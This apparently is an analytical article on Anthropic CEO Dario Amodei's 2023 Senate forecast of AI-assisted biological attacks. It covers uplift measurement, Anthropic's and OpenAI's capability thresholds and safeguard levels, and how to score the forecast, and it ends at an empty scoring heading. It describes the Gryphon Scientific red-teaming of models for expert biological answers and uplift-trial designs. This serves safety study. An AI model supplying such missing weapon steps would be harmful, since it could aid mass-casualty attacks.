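# AI company leaders' 2023 predictions of AI-assisted biological weapons, scored against what happened

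## What do the companies mean by uplift, thresholds and safeguard levels?

In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate that within two to three years AI systems might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began to release models under stronger safeguards against this danger. Observers disagree over whether the safeguards proved the warning right, partly because of a few terms that the companies defined only after Amodei spoke.

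### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with only the internet and other ordinary tools. The direct way to measure it is with an experiment like the one Anthropic (2023) sketched in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. Researchers would take people whose expertise resembles that of real attackers, split them into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how often each group succeeds.

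Suppose researchers recruit 200 people without laboratory training, give half of them an AI model, and set everyone the same harmless laboratory task. Five of the 100 people without the model succeed, and 15 of the 100 with it. The ratio of the success rates is 3, and the difference is 10 percentage points. Both are correct measures of uplift, but one can change while the other stays the same. If the rates were 60% and 70%, the difference would still be 10 points, but the ratio would be less than 1.2. If they were 0.1% and 0.3%, the ratio would still be 3, but the difference would be only 0.2 points.

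A headline such as "the model tripled success" therefore means little without the starting rate. The danger also depends on how many people would try. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% means two more successes on average among 1,000 determined people, but almost certainly no more among ten. The size of the experiment matters too, because with 20 people in each group, rates of 5% and 15% are one success and three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

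### Barriers other than knowledge

Making a biological weapon takes information, but also materials, equipment, money, time, hands-on skill and, above all, someone who wants to do it. A failure in any one of these can stop the attempt.

The same proportional uplift can mean very different practical danger, depending on how hard the other parts of a project are. Suppose a beginner has a 20% chance of finding the right knowledge, a 10% chance of managing the practical work and a 50% chance of getting the materials. If the three are independent, the chance of doing all of them is 1%. A model that raises the chance of finding the knowledge to 80% and changes nothing else raises the total to 4%. If only one beginner in a thousand could manage the practical work, the same model would still quadruple the total, but only from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000.

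Most of the argument is about the practical hurdle. Laboratory workers rely on "tacit" knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as how a procedure looks when it is going well or which small deviation from the instructions will ruin it. If people can learn this only from each other at the bench, a system that produces text does not remove the main obstacle. The opposing view is that a beginner can describe a failure to a model, unlike a textbook, and ask what went wrong, and that answering such questions is much of what a supervisor does. On that view, the model raises the second figure in the example as well as the first. A written test of the model cannot settle this because it does not show whether a beginner could act on the answers.

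OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, uses the broader definition. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities that include "skill-building" and "assistance with laboratory work" as well as access to expert knowledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) assumes that attackers already have funding and up to a year to spend, and lack only specialised expertise. Both companies also assume that someone intends to attack. Neither definition includes an estimate of how many people want to build such a weapon, so a model could cross either company's threshold even if nobody ever attempts an attack.

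### The two companies' thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic published its first on 19 September 2023, eight weeks after the Senate hearing. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to issue a framework of this kind and that 11 others have followed. Amodei's testimony therefore could not have referred to any of these thresholds, and scoring it against them means applying a later measure.

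Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 was the ordinary level for its models. ASL-3 adds measures to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and security against theft of the model by non-state attackers. At first Anthropic also applied the labels to models, so "an ASL-3 model" meant one with dangerous abilities. Since October 2024 the labels have officially referred only to safeguards. People still use the older phrase, which confuses a model's abilities with the safeguards applied to it.

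OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs strong safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it could help experts create highly dangerous new threats or could do the whole job without people. In that case, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

The companies' lower thresholds, which concern people with little training, are the relevant ones for the 2023 warning. In October 2024 Anthropic defined its lower threshold as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons", and gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. OpenAI's refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats".

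The two companies describe roughly the same people. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and neither company means a random member of the public. The tasks differ more. Anthropic's wording extends to using the weapon, and in 2024 it included nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI only keeps under study. OpenAI's wording covers only creating the threat, but it requires that the help enable the person to do so, which is arguably a higher bar than significant help. Anthropic's wording also varied within its own policy. The detailed definition at the back uses "or" instead of "and" in "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so serious help at a single stage might be enough.

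Both definitions are vague about quantity, giving no ratio or difference in success rates for "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and that it kept a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to act.

OpenAI measures uplift against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots came into general use. Anthropic's baseline is "2023-level online resources", though it concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Both companies fixed the date deliberately, because a person in 2026 can turn to many capable AI systems. A new model may add little to what those systems already offer, yet add a great deal to what the same person could have done in 2021. Anthropic's first policy had already excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, on the ground that one dangerous model does not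 excuse another. These baselines suit a forecast about AI in general, which is what Amodei offered, but they are a poor guide to how much difference one company's product makes on its own.

### How Anthropic changed its wording

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* repeatedly. The largest change was version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026. The latest revision, version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026.

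| Version | Threshold for people with little expertise | Next threshold up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Access would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" | Left for later |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds | Left for later |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), March 2025 | Same words, with the new label CBRN-3 | CBRN-4: substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs" |
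| Anthropic, February 2026 | Same people; only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Significant help with weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Same as February | A model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind new weapons, with damage like that of COVID-19 or worse |

To apply the 2023 definition, Anthropic had to judge how much more likely a catastrophe had become than it was with search engines and textbooks alone. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2024 definition is about ability rather than risk. It specifies the sort of person who receives the help, which makes a test easier to design, and as worded it sets no minimum size for the weapon's effects.

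Anthropic did not loosen or tighten its definition of the lower threshold in the months before it first used ASL-3, which matters for judging the events of 2025. In March 2025 it renamed the threshold without changing its wording. According to Anthropic's list of versions, a revision on 14 May only narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must protect against.

The 2026 rewrite changed the substance of the thresholds. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons without explanation; Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think them unlikely to lead to catastrophe. It made scale a criterion again by requiring "catastrophic damages", but gave no figure, and it removed the baseline year from the lower threshold. A crude weapon with few victims could have counted in 2025 but would be hard to count now. The meaning of a claim that a model has or has not reached "the"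 threshold therefore depends on when the claim was made.

Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, and turned its most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the protections already in place, and its 2026 policy commits to maintaining or improving ASL-3 protections for models that reach the lower threshold, whatever its competitors do.

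### Crossed, not ruled out, or protected anyway

A company's decision to release a model under stronger safeguards does not by itself show that the model has crossed the threshold. A model crosses the threshold if, without its safeguards, it would give someone with basic technical training significant help towards a weapon. To claim that a model has done so, a company would need positive evidence of that help.

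Saying that a company cannot rule out that a model has passed the threshold is a much weaker claim than saying that it has. From October 2024, Anthropic's staff had to make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold, and the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether the case was good enough. If it was not, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The case also had to leave a margin for later improvements, such as better prompting or further training by someone who had stolen the model. A model could therefore fail the test while some way short of the threshold, and even a harmless model could fail if its evaluations were poor. Anthropic warned in a note to the policy that there could be a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot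 exclude the risk to its satisfaction.

A company may also apply safeguards before it has decided whether a model needs them. When Anthropic first used ASL-3, in May 2025, it said it had "not yet determined" whether the new model, Claude Opus 4, required the protections, though it had judged that the previous model did not. It called the decision proactive and said one reason for it was the chance to develop and test the measures before they became necessary. It reserved the right to remove them if the model turned out not to need them.

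Suppose a company estimates a 20% chance that its model has crossed the threshold. It can't rule out that the model has crossed, but it also has far too little confidence to say that it has. Switching on the safeguards could be reasonable, even though the model would be below the threshold in four out of five such cases. An outsider can infer from the activation that the company's doubt had grown. That is some evidence about the model, and its strength depends on how good the tests were and how cautious the company is.

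Companies also have a commercial reason to delay safeguards, since strong ones cost money and can block legitimate users. Williams and Freund report that one justification for the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy was that the old version had discouraged the company from declaring higher thresholds crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or even a pause. A company could therefore activate safeguards too early out of caution or too late out of self-interest, and the activation alone does not show which. OpenAI's position also shifted quickly. In April 2025 it still held that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe biological risks, though it expected that to change soon. It activated its High safeguards in July.

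## What exactly did Anthropic's chief executive say in 2023?

Amodei gave the biological warning several times in the summer of 2023, in different words each time. In the most careful version, which was in writing, he warned of a "substantial risk" unless someone put safeguards in place. He told senators the same afternoon that the danger was "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". In an interview two weeks later, he suggested that the odds could be 50-50. Scoring the prediction requires choosing one of these versions or scoring them all.

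### A first version, two weeks earlier

At a technology conference in Utah on 10 July 2023, a journalist asked Amodei how worried people should be about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Amodei divided the dangers into short, medium and long term. According to Fortune (2023), he said the medium-term danger was that "in a couple years" models would be good enough at science, engineering and biology for people to do "very bad things" that they could not have done otherwise. He gave no probability and named no particular weapon.

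Amodei sounds calmer in the full transcript, published in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), than in that line alone. He said that people shouldn't "freak out", since these things would not happen tomorrow. He also said he advised governments to plan for where AI would be in two years, because robust regulation takes about that long to put in place. So he was already using a horizon of about two years for a reason unrelated to biology.

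### The written testimony

On 25 July 2023, Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he argued that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI systems could already supply some of it. He extrapolated this trend to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a "substantial risk" that, without "appropriate guardrails", they could supply "all the missing pieces".

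Amodei also hedged the consequence, writing that such systems "could greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical capability for a large-scale attack. He did not write that an attack would happen, or even that one was probable. The clause about guardrails makes the forecast conditional, so it has not failed if attackers get no help because developers' safeguards work.

Other passages in the same document are blunter. Amodei wrote of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security over the next 2 to 3 years", defined medium-term risks in general as those "we will face in two to three years", and urged Congress to make policy for the technology that would exist in two to three years. His use of the same period in all three places suggests a round figure for "soon, but not yet" more than a number worked out for biology.

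### What the senators heard

Amodei submitted a long written statement and read out a shorter one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows two changes in the key passage. He left out the clause about guardrails, and he replaced the cautious follow-on about what "could" widen the range of actors with a reference to AI systems "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

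Amodei kept the words "substantial risk" in his speech, so he was still describing a possibility. But someone who heard only the speech would have thought the risk followed from technical progress alone. He did mention shortly afterwards that Anthropic had put mitigations into its own models, and the written statement went into the record with the condition included. He most likely left the condition out of the speech to be brief.

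During the questions Amodei dated the danger in four separate answers, and never returned to the phrase "substantial risk".

| What the senator had asked about | Amodei's words on timing |
|---|---|
| Countermeasures against dangerous AI (Blumenthal) | Biological risks "are likely to come in 2 to 3 years" |
| Dependence on chips from Taiwan (Hawley) | "2 to 3 years for some of these very scary applications" |
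| What Congress should do now (Hawley) | "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" |
| Open-source models (Blumenthal) | "2 to 3 years for the frontier models for the biorisks" |

"Likely" is a stronger term than "substantial risk". It ordinarily means more probable than not, while even a 10% chance of a catastrophe is a substantial risk. Amodei probably did not mean to raise his estimate, since he was speaking off the cuff and, in the same sentence, referred to what he had "stated in testimony" as if repeating it.

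The answer that names calendar years is harder to interpret. If it is a forecast, "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" is wider at both ends than two to three years from the hearing, which is 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026. But Hawley had asked what Congress ought to do, and "target" may refer to the date by which lawmakers should have rules in force. Amodei then said that without restraints on what people can do with AI, "we're going to have a really bad time". He was open about the political purpose of his warning, saying he named the years "to focus people's minds on the biorisks".

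### The company's post and the 50-50 estimate

The next day, Anthropic published its own account in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post about "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The company worried that the biological risks, if unmitigated, "may" materialise "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more". This warning was again conditional, and "may" made it tentative. The phrase skips the fourth year, so Anthropic was apparently contrasting soon with later rather than giving a precise period.

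The post describes the risk more specifically than the testimony does. Anthropic thought that models without mitigations could provide uplift, meaning they could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone and let that person complete tasks that would otherwise be out of reach. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Its forecast was therefore that a danger already present in weak form in July 2023 would grow. The company did not say how large the danger would have to be to matter.

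Amodei gave the only number in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, published online on 8 August 2023. Patel asked him to make his Senate testimony more concrete, and Amodei complained that various people had misunderstood it. He said he was worried about the hard-to-find pieces of a long process, not about a chatbot repeating alarming facts that anyone could look up. For those pieces, he said, the trend across models showed "every sign" of "a real problem" in two or three years.

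Patel then brought up GPT-2, an early model whose full release OpenAI had held back over fears of misuse. He said those fears looked laughable in hindsight and asked whether people were worrying too much again. Amodei replied that there was now far more evidence, but still uncertainty. He said that in two or three years "we might be there" and that the risk was substantial, but he would not call it certain: "It could be 50-50."

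This probability is imprecise, because Amodei said "could be" rather than "is" and did not define what being "there" would involve. It still helps in interpreting his other statements. Within a few minutes he had described the same belief as "every sign" of a problem and as something like a coin toss, so his emphatic phrases probably expressed moderate confidence. When he said "likely" at the hearing, he may have meant much the same.

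Later in 2023, Anthropic's leaders stopped giving dates. In November, according to Anthropic, Amodei spoke about its Responsible Scaling Policy at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He said the serious threats would come at an unknown point in the near future and stressed how hard it is to predict when AI will acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one. In December his co-founder Kaplan (2023) told senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that existing systems posed no "imminent concern". He gave no date for biological misuse. Neither man withdrew the July forecast, and Kaplan's remark is consistent with it, since Amodei had never said that the models of 2023 were dangerous. The Bletchley speech fits less well, because the July forecast had given a window only one year wide.

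### The testing behind the forecast

Anthropic based the warning on about six months of work with outside specialists. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that the company hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The experts spent more than 150 hours probing Anthropic's model, or about a month of full-time work for one person. That is plenty of time to find out whether a model can produce worrying answers, but not much to measure how much those answers would help someone.

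The experts used a private version of the model, without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public one. Anthropic reported that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed information at an expert's level. It did so infrequently in most of the areas the experts studied, but more often in some. Larger models did better. Amodei told the Senate that models at the time could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

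Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a Senate forum in December how his team had tested the models. The team wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge and asked each one at least ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost all the questions correctly at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always.

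By this account the models fell short mainly in reliability. Amodei had told Patel, more mildly, that the models mostly could not yet supply the key missing pieces, though sometimes they could. The two men may have counted different things as key pieces, or they may have been describing different models, since Gryphon had worked with several developers by December. Either way, the remaining protection was that users could not depend on the answers, and Amodei told Patel that the models' tendency to make things up was "the thing that's keeping us safe".

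The forecast also needed evidence of a trend. Gryphon asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions of a model that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. The simulated older models did significantly worse. The repetition made each measurement precise, but the comparison reached back a year at most, and Amodei was projecting two to three years ahead. Casagrande took the results to suggest an even earlier date. He said that if his team had done its study a year later, in 2024, models that could truly aid misuse "might already be available".

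None of this testing had a control group. Experts can tell which questions to ask and which answers to trust, but beginners can't. Anthropic acknowledged in its post that a comparison with a search engine was a very important experiment still to run. Semafor concluded in November 2023 that there was not yet enough evidence that language models raised the risk of bioterrorism beyond that posed by search engines.

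In 2023 the research organisation RAND, working with Gryphon, ran a first comparison by asking several teams to plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Casagrande said that the teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of their plans but no differently on the science, and he warned that the number of teams was small. He offered two explanations for the weak result: the models still made too many errors to support a project of many steps, or the participants did not yet know how to use them well. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment of this design, apparently the same one, as having found no statistically significant difference between the plans. That result does not contradict what Amodei said about 2023, but he was forecasting a large effect when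 controlled work had not clearly detected any.

The public had to take most of the evidence on trust. Amodei told the Senate that he would describe the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", and offered private briefings to any senator who wanted more. He added that the officials and researchers whom Anthropic had briefed all found the results "disquieting". When Semafor asked about the experiments, the company declined to say more. Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, since a full report would show where the models were most useful to an attacker. But without scores, outsiders could not redo the extrapolation, and only the company and a contractor it had paid vouched for the findings in public.

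### How the extrapolation worked

Amodei called the forecast a "straightforward extrapolation" but never set out the whole argument in one place. The first step was growth in the resources that go into training. He told the Senate that one can roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing 2 to 5 times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year.

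Multiplying the slowest of these rates gives growth of about 5.7 times a year (2 × 1.4 × 2), and multiplying the fastest gives 20 times (5 × 2 × 2). That comes to 32 to 400 times over two years and about 180 to 8,000 times over three. Kaplan made the same multiplication argument in December and wrote that the computation going into the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, which matches the fast end of Amodei's figures for chips.

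More resources make a better model. Developers track this through the "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss falls very regularly as training grows, and Amodei told Patel that it is sometimes predictable to several significant figures.

Amodei then turned from average performance to particular dangerous answers. He had seen models acquire skills such as arithmetic quite suddenly, but the probability a model gave to the right answer had been climbing long before it got a sum right, from perhaps one in a million to one in a thousand. When Patel suggested that the biological answers might go from right one time in 100 to one time in ten, Amodei replied "Exactly".

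Growing reliability matters so much because a project has many steps. Suppose a project needs correct answers to ten hard questions, and the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets each question right half the time will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per question, it will get all ten right 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. A model could therefore look harmless for years and then become useful within one or two model generations. This is the best reason to read "unreliably" as a warning rather than a reassurance.

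These steps explain why the danger should grow, but not when it would arrive. Estimating a date requires knowing how far the models of 2023 were from the dangerous level, and Anthropic did not publish an estimate of that. At Amodei's growth rates, models would reach that level in about 1.5 to 2.7 years if they needed a hundred times more effective computing, and in 2.3 to 4 years if they needed a thousand times more. "Two to three years" is compatible with both, and choosing between them depended on test results that outsiders could not see.

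The argument could also fail at several points. For example, growth in resources might have stalled. Amodei told Patel that shortages of data and computing power could happen, but that he would not bet on them. By his own account, this part of the forecast held up. When Patel interviewed him again about three years later, he said the technology had advanced "about as I expected it to go", plus or minus a year or two. That margin is at least as wide as the window he had given the Senate.

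Inferring a particular skill from the loss is less reliable. "Specific abilities are actually very hard to predict", Amodei told Patel, comparing them to the weather on one day rather than the average for a season. The Senate forecast was about a specific ability. It had some direct support, because Gryphon had measured the relevant answers rather than inferring them from the loss. But the forecast was that models would supply *all* the missing pieces, so the date depends on when they can supply the hardest one, which a rising average does little to predict.

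Hands-on skill is another weak point. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, told Semafor that people project new technologies forward as if progress were "linear and straightforward" and leave out the difficulties of those who have to use them. She had found in her research that each stage of a weapons project needed different, highly trained specialists with hands-on experience. Amodei did count unwritten know-how among the missing pieces, and told Patel that models were beginning to supply some of it.

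### How the claim hardened in retelling

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was the first to restate Amodei's estimate, and he did so before Amodei spoke. Having read the written statements, he said in his opening remarks that "a number of you" had put the timeline at "2 years before we see" some of the most severe biological dangers. "It may be shorter", he added, because chips and algorithms were improving so fast. Blumenthal left out the upper end of Amodei's range and the word "risk". His reason for shortening the estimate was also mistaken, because Amodei had already included that growth in his estimate of two to three years.

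Later Blumenthal told the witnesses that "superhuman AI" was "perhaps just a couple of years away", that they all seemed to agree, and that they had described it in terms of viruses and pandemics. This merged two forecasts, which Amodei separated in his reply by putting fully autonomous systems somewhat later than the biological risks. Bengio said the timeline was very uncertain and could be a few years or a couple of decades.

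Journalists shortened the claim in different ways. According to IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, Amodei feared that people could use AI to create dangerous viruses and other bioweapons "in as little as two years". The phrase is defensible because two years was the near end of his range, but it presents the earliest date as the forecast. The article later reports his prediction that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. It also notes that sceptics saw a commercial motive in such warnings, since exaggerating what AI can do helps companies sell it.

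In the Reuters report *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, Bartz quoted Amodei as saying that current tools could fill in some of the steps, but ended the quotation just before "albeit incompletely and unreliably". She also joined two sentences that are separate in the official record and left out the words about a "substantial risk" where she joined them. She did make clear that, according to Amodei, AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon and the risk was "medium-term", but she gave no date. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with a warning that AI was "much closer than anticipated" to helping to produce weapons of mass destruction, a comparison with earlier expectations that Amodei had not made in his opening statement.

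Other reporters kept the hedges. The Washington Times (2023) included both the phrase "substantial risk" and the timeframe of two to three years, and Fox News quoted the central sentence almost in full. Both outlets relied on Amodei's spoken remarks, so neither passage includes the condition about guardrails.

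## How precise was the prediction, and how can it be scored?

*Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, tells analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of whatever they forecast, because nobody can assess the accuracy of an unclear forecast. By this standard, Amodei stated the timing well, the nature of the event fairly well and the likelihood badly. He also attached a condition, which complicates all three.

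### What Amodei specified

The timing was the most precise part of the prediction. "Two to three years" is much narrower than the phrases forecasters often use. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey the CIA cleared for release in 1994, Wark asked intelligence analysts what "next few years" meant. About a third chose two to five years, slightly fewer chose two to four, and a fifth chose two to three.

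The predicted event was that AI systems would be able to fill in "all the missing pieces", meaning the hard-to-find knowledge and unwritten know-how that an attack needs. Amodei never published a list of the pieces, for good reason, and he didn't say how often a model would have to be right, how skilled its user would be, or how many victims would make an attack "large-scale". A model that could supply nine pieces out of ten would still have worried him, but it would not satisfy his wording.

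He expressed the probability in words at the hearing and gave a number only in the interview published two weeks later. The prediction applied only if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" were missing. He did not specify which guardrails would be appropriate or whether one careless developer would be enough to meet the condition.

### Four readings

Amodei's statements support four different claims, and each needs different evidence.

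| Reading | Claim | What would count as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) can, without safeguards, supply all the hard-to-find knowledge that an attack needs | Experts test such a model on every hard step and find it reliable |
| Uplift | Such a model makes novices, people with little or no laboratory training, much more able to do the relevant work | In controlled trials, many more novices succeed with the model than with ordinary tools |
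| Precaution | A developer can no longer rule out that its model is dangerous in this way | The developer says so, or acts on that basis |
| Harm | AI materially helps an actual biological attack or a serious attempt | Investigators establish that the attackers received such help |

The capability reading comes from the "missing pieces" sentence. It concerns only what a model can do, so researchers can test it without recruiting novices. The test has to cover every step, because a model with a high average score could still keep failing at one indispensable step.

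The uplift reading comes from the consequence Amodei described, that AI "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for an attack. Anthropic's post the next day explicitly compared using a model with "solely having internet access". Since Amodei put no figure on "greatly", a scorer should choose one before seeing any results. It should be a difference in success rates and not only a ratio, because a tiny gain can produce a large ratio. The task matters too, because writing a better plan doesn't show that a novice could carry it out. A trial that finds no effect counts against the prediction only if it was big enough to detect a large effect and used a model from the period the prediction covers.

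The precaution reading depends on the word "risk". Amodei's written testimony described the biological danger as one of the risks "we will face in two to three years", and a company that cannot exclude a danger does face a risk. This reading is the easiest to check, since companies announce their decisions to take precautions, but it is also the easiest to satisfy. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reproduces a note from a 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iraq, in which analysts said they used "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely "or even remote" event with serious consequences. By that usage, a company could honestly say it cannot rule out a danger that has a 5% chance of occurring.

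Amodei's spoken remarks give some support to the harm reading. He spoke of "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" and warned that without restraints "we're going to have a really bad time". An attack with substantial help from AI would be strong evidence for his view, but a year without one is almost no evidence against it. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given year is 1% if models are harmless and 3% if they are dangerous. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that models are dangerous should lower it only to 49.5% after a year without an attack, but raise it to 75% if an attack happens.

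### Which reading fits the words best

The capability reading fits best. The "missing pieces" clause, which appears almost word for word in both the written and the spoken testimony, describes what Amodei was extrapolating. His evidence also concerned capability, since his experts had measured models' answers rather than people's performance.

The uplift reading is nearly as well supported. In the spoken version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded it, the forecast itself includes a greater number of attackers, which is also why a model's knowledge matters. The two readings should be scored separately because a model could supply every missing piece while novices gain little from it. In that case, Amodei was right about the technology but wrong about how much it would matter.

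Amodei's wording gives little support to reading his prediction as a forecast of actual harm. He told the senators that the need for specialised expertise was "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks", so he recognised that there were others. In writing, he referred to people's technical capability but did not estimate how many of them would want to use it. The absence of an attack therefore does not show that his prediction was wrong.

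The precaution reading fits badly for a different reason. Amodei's "substantial risk" described his uncertainty in 2023 about what later models would be able to do, while a company that "cannot rule out" a danger in 2025 is describing its uncertainty about a model that already exists. If Amodei thought in 2023 that the odds for 2025 or 2026 were about even, a company that still could not tell in 2025 has mainly confirmed that the question was open. This gives his forecast some support, because a stall in progress would have made the danger implausible. Amodei also told the senators that being able to measure the risk was "really the critical thing", without which regulation would be "a rubber stamp", but there he was asking Congress to solve the measurement problem, not forecasting what models would be able to do.

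### The forecast window

The window of two to three years after the hearing runs from 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026. Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, about two months before the window opened, and OpenAI activated its High safeguards in July 2025, the month the window opened.

Under the capability and uplift readings, an early arrival does not count against the prediction. Amodei was extrapolating to the systems "we expect to see in 2-3 years", so he was predicting what models would be like by then, not when the first dangerous one would appear. If a model had the capability in May 2025, the stronger models that followed presumably had it too, so the claim was still true when the window opened.

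A company's decision can be dated, as an attack could be. Judged strictly, the first activation, in May 2025, was early, coming about 22 months after the hearing instead of at least 24. That is an error of roughly 8%, which is small for a forecast that depends on extrapolating a trend. Amodei's looser versions would remove the error because both include May 2025. He wrote of grave threats "over the next 2 to 3 years", a period that began on the day he testified, and his "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" runs to the end of 2026.

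A wider window deserves less credit because it is more likely to be right by chance. If the capability is certain to arrive within ten years of the hearing, and every year is equally likely, a guess of one particular year will be right 10% of the time, a guess of two years 20% and a guess of three years 30%. A scorer who widens the window after seeing an early event gives Amodei credit for that extra luck. It is fairer to keep the strict window and score an arrival in May 2025 as right in substance but slightly early. An arrival earlier than predicted is also the more harmful kind of error in a warning, because it leaves governments less time to prepare.

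The window applies to the date of the model, not the date the evidence is published. A trial published in autumn 2026 can still test the forecast if it used a model from before 25 July, but a trial of a 2023 model cannot, whenever it is published.

### What probability did he give?

"Likely" has the clearest meaning of Amodei's three expressions. ODNI defines it as a probability of 55% to 80%. Other official scales differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists ranges of 60% to 90% for NATO, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 66% to 100% for the UN's climate panel. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), members of the public gave an average best estimate of 73% when they read the word in an intelligence report and 75% when they saw it alone. A figure of 70% is within all these ranges and is a fair translation of what Amodei told Senator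 Blumenthal.

"Substantial risk" is not on ODNI's scale. The closest phrase with a record of use is "serious possibility", which American analysts used in a 1951 estimate of the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had meant. According to Issues in Science and Technology, their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or 20% to 80%. Wark found no consensus on the phrase either. He also asked about "substantial", but only as a description of a portion of something. The most common answer was 20% to 50%, and more than a third of respondents refused to give a figure.

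"Substantial risk" could therefore reasonably mean any probability from about 20% upwards. The phrase can be misleading, because an analyst using ODNI's scale has to call an event with a 30% chance "unlikely", yet a 30% chance of a new route to mass killing is plainly a substantial risk. Listeners also tend to take a speaker's alarm as a sign of high probability. In October 2005, researchers asked a group of experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health specialists said around 10%. The technology experts at the same meeting gave higher figures, and Issues in Science and Technology suggests that they had seen how worried the specialists were and assumed that the probability must be high. Senators listening to Amodei could easily have made the same inference.

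Amodei's remark, "It could be 50-50", may be less exact than it looks. Fischhoff (1999) found that some people who answer "50" in surveys about risks mean that they have no idea. The surplus of 50s disappeared when the survey offered a scale with explicit options. De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) also found, in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, that people may say "fifty-fifty" without intending the number 50%. Amodei's remark is somewhat loose in this way, but he was not saying that he had no idea. He had just told Patel that he and his colleagues had seen many such abilities emerge and were "well calibrated", though still uncertain. Treating the remark as 0.5 is probably about right, with a wide margin on either side.

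Numbers would have served the senators better than words. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) found that readers recovered the intended probability more accurately from a numerical range than from a word, and that adding the word to the range did not help further. They also mention that people may prefer words because words are harder for others to check. Amodei volunteered a number within weeks, which is evidence against that motive in his case.

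### Scoring the forecast

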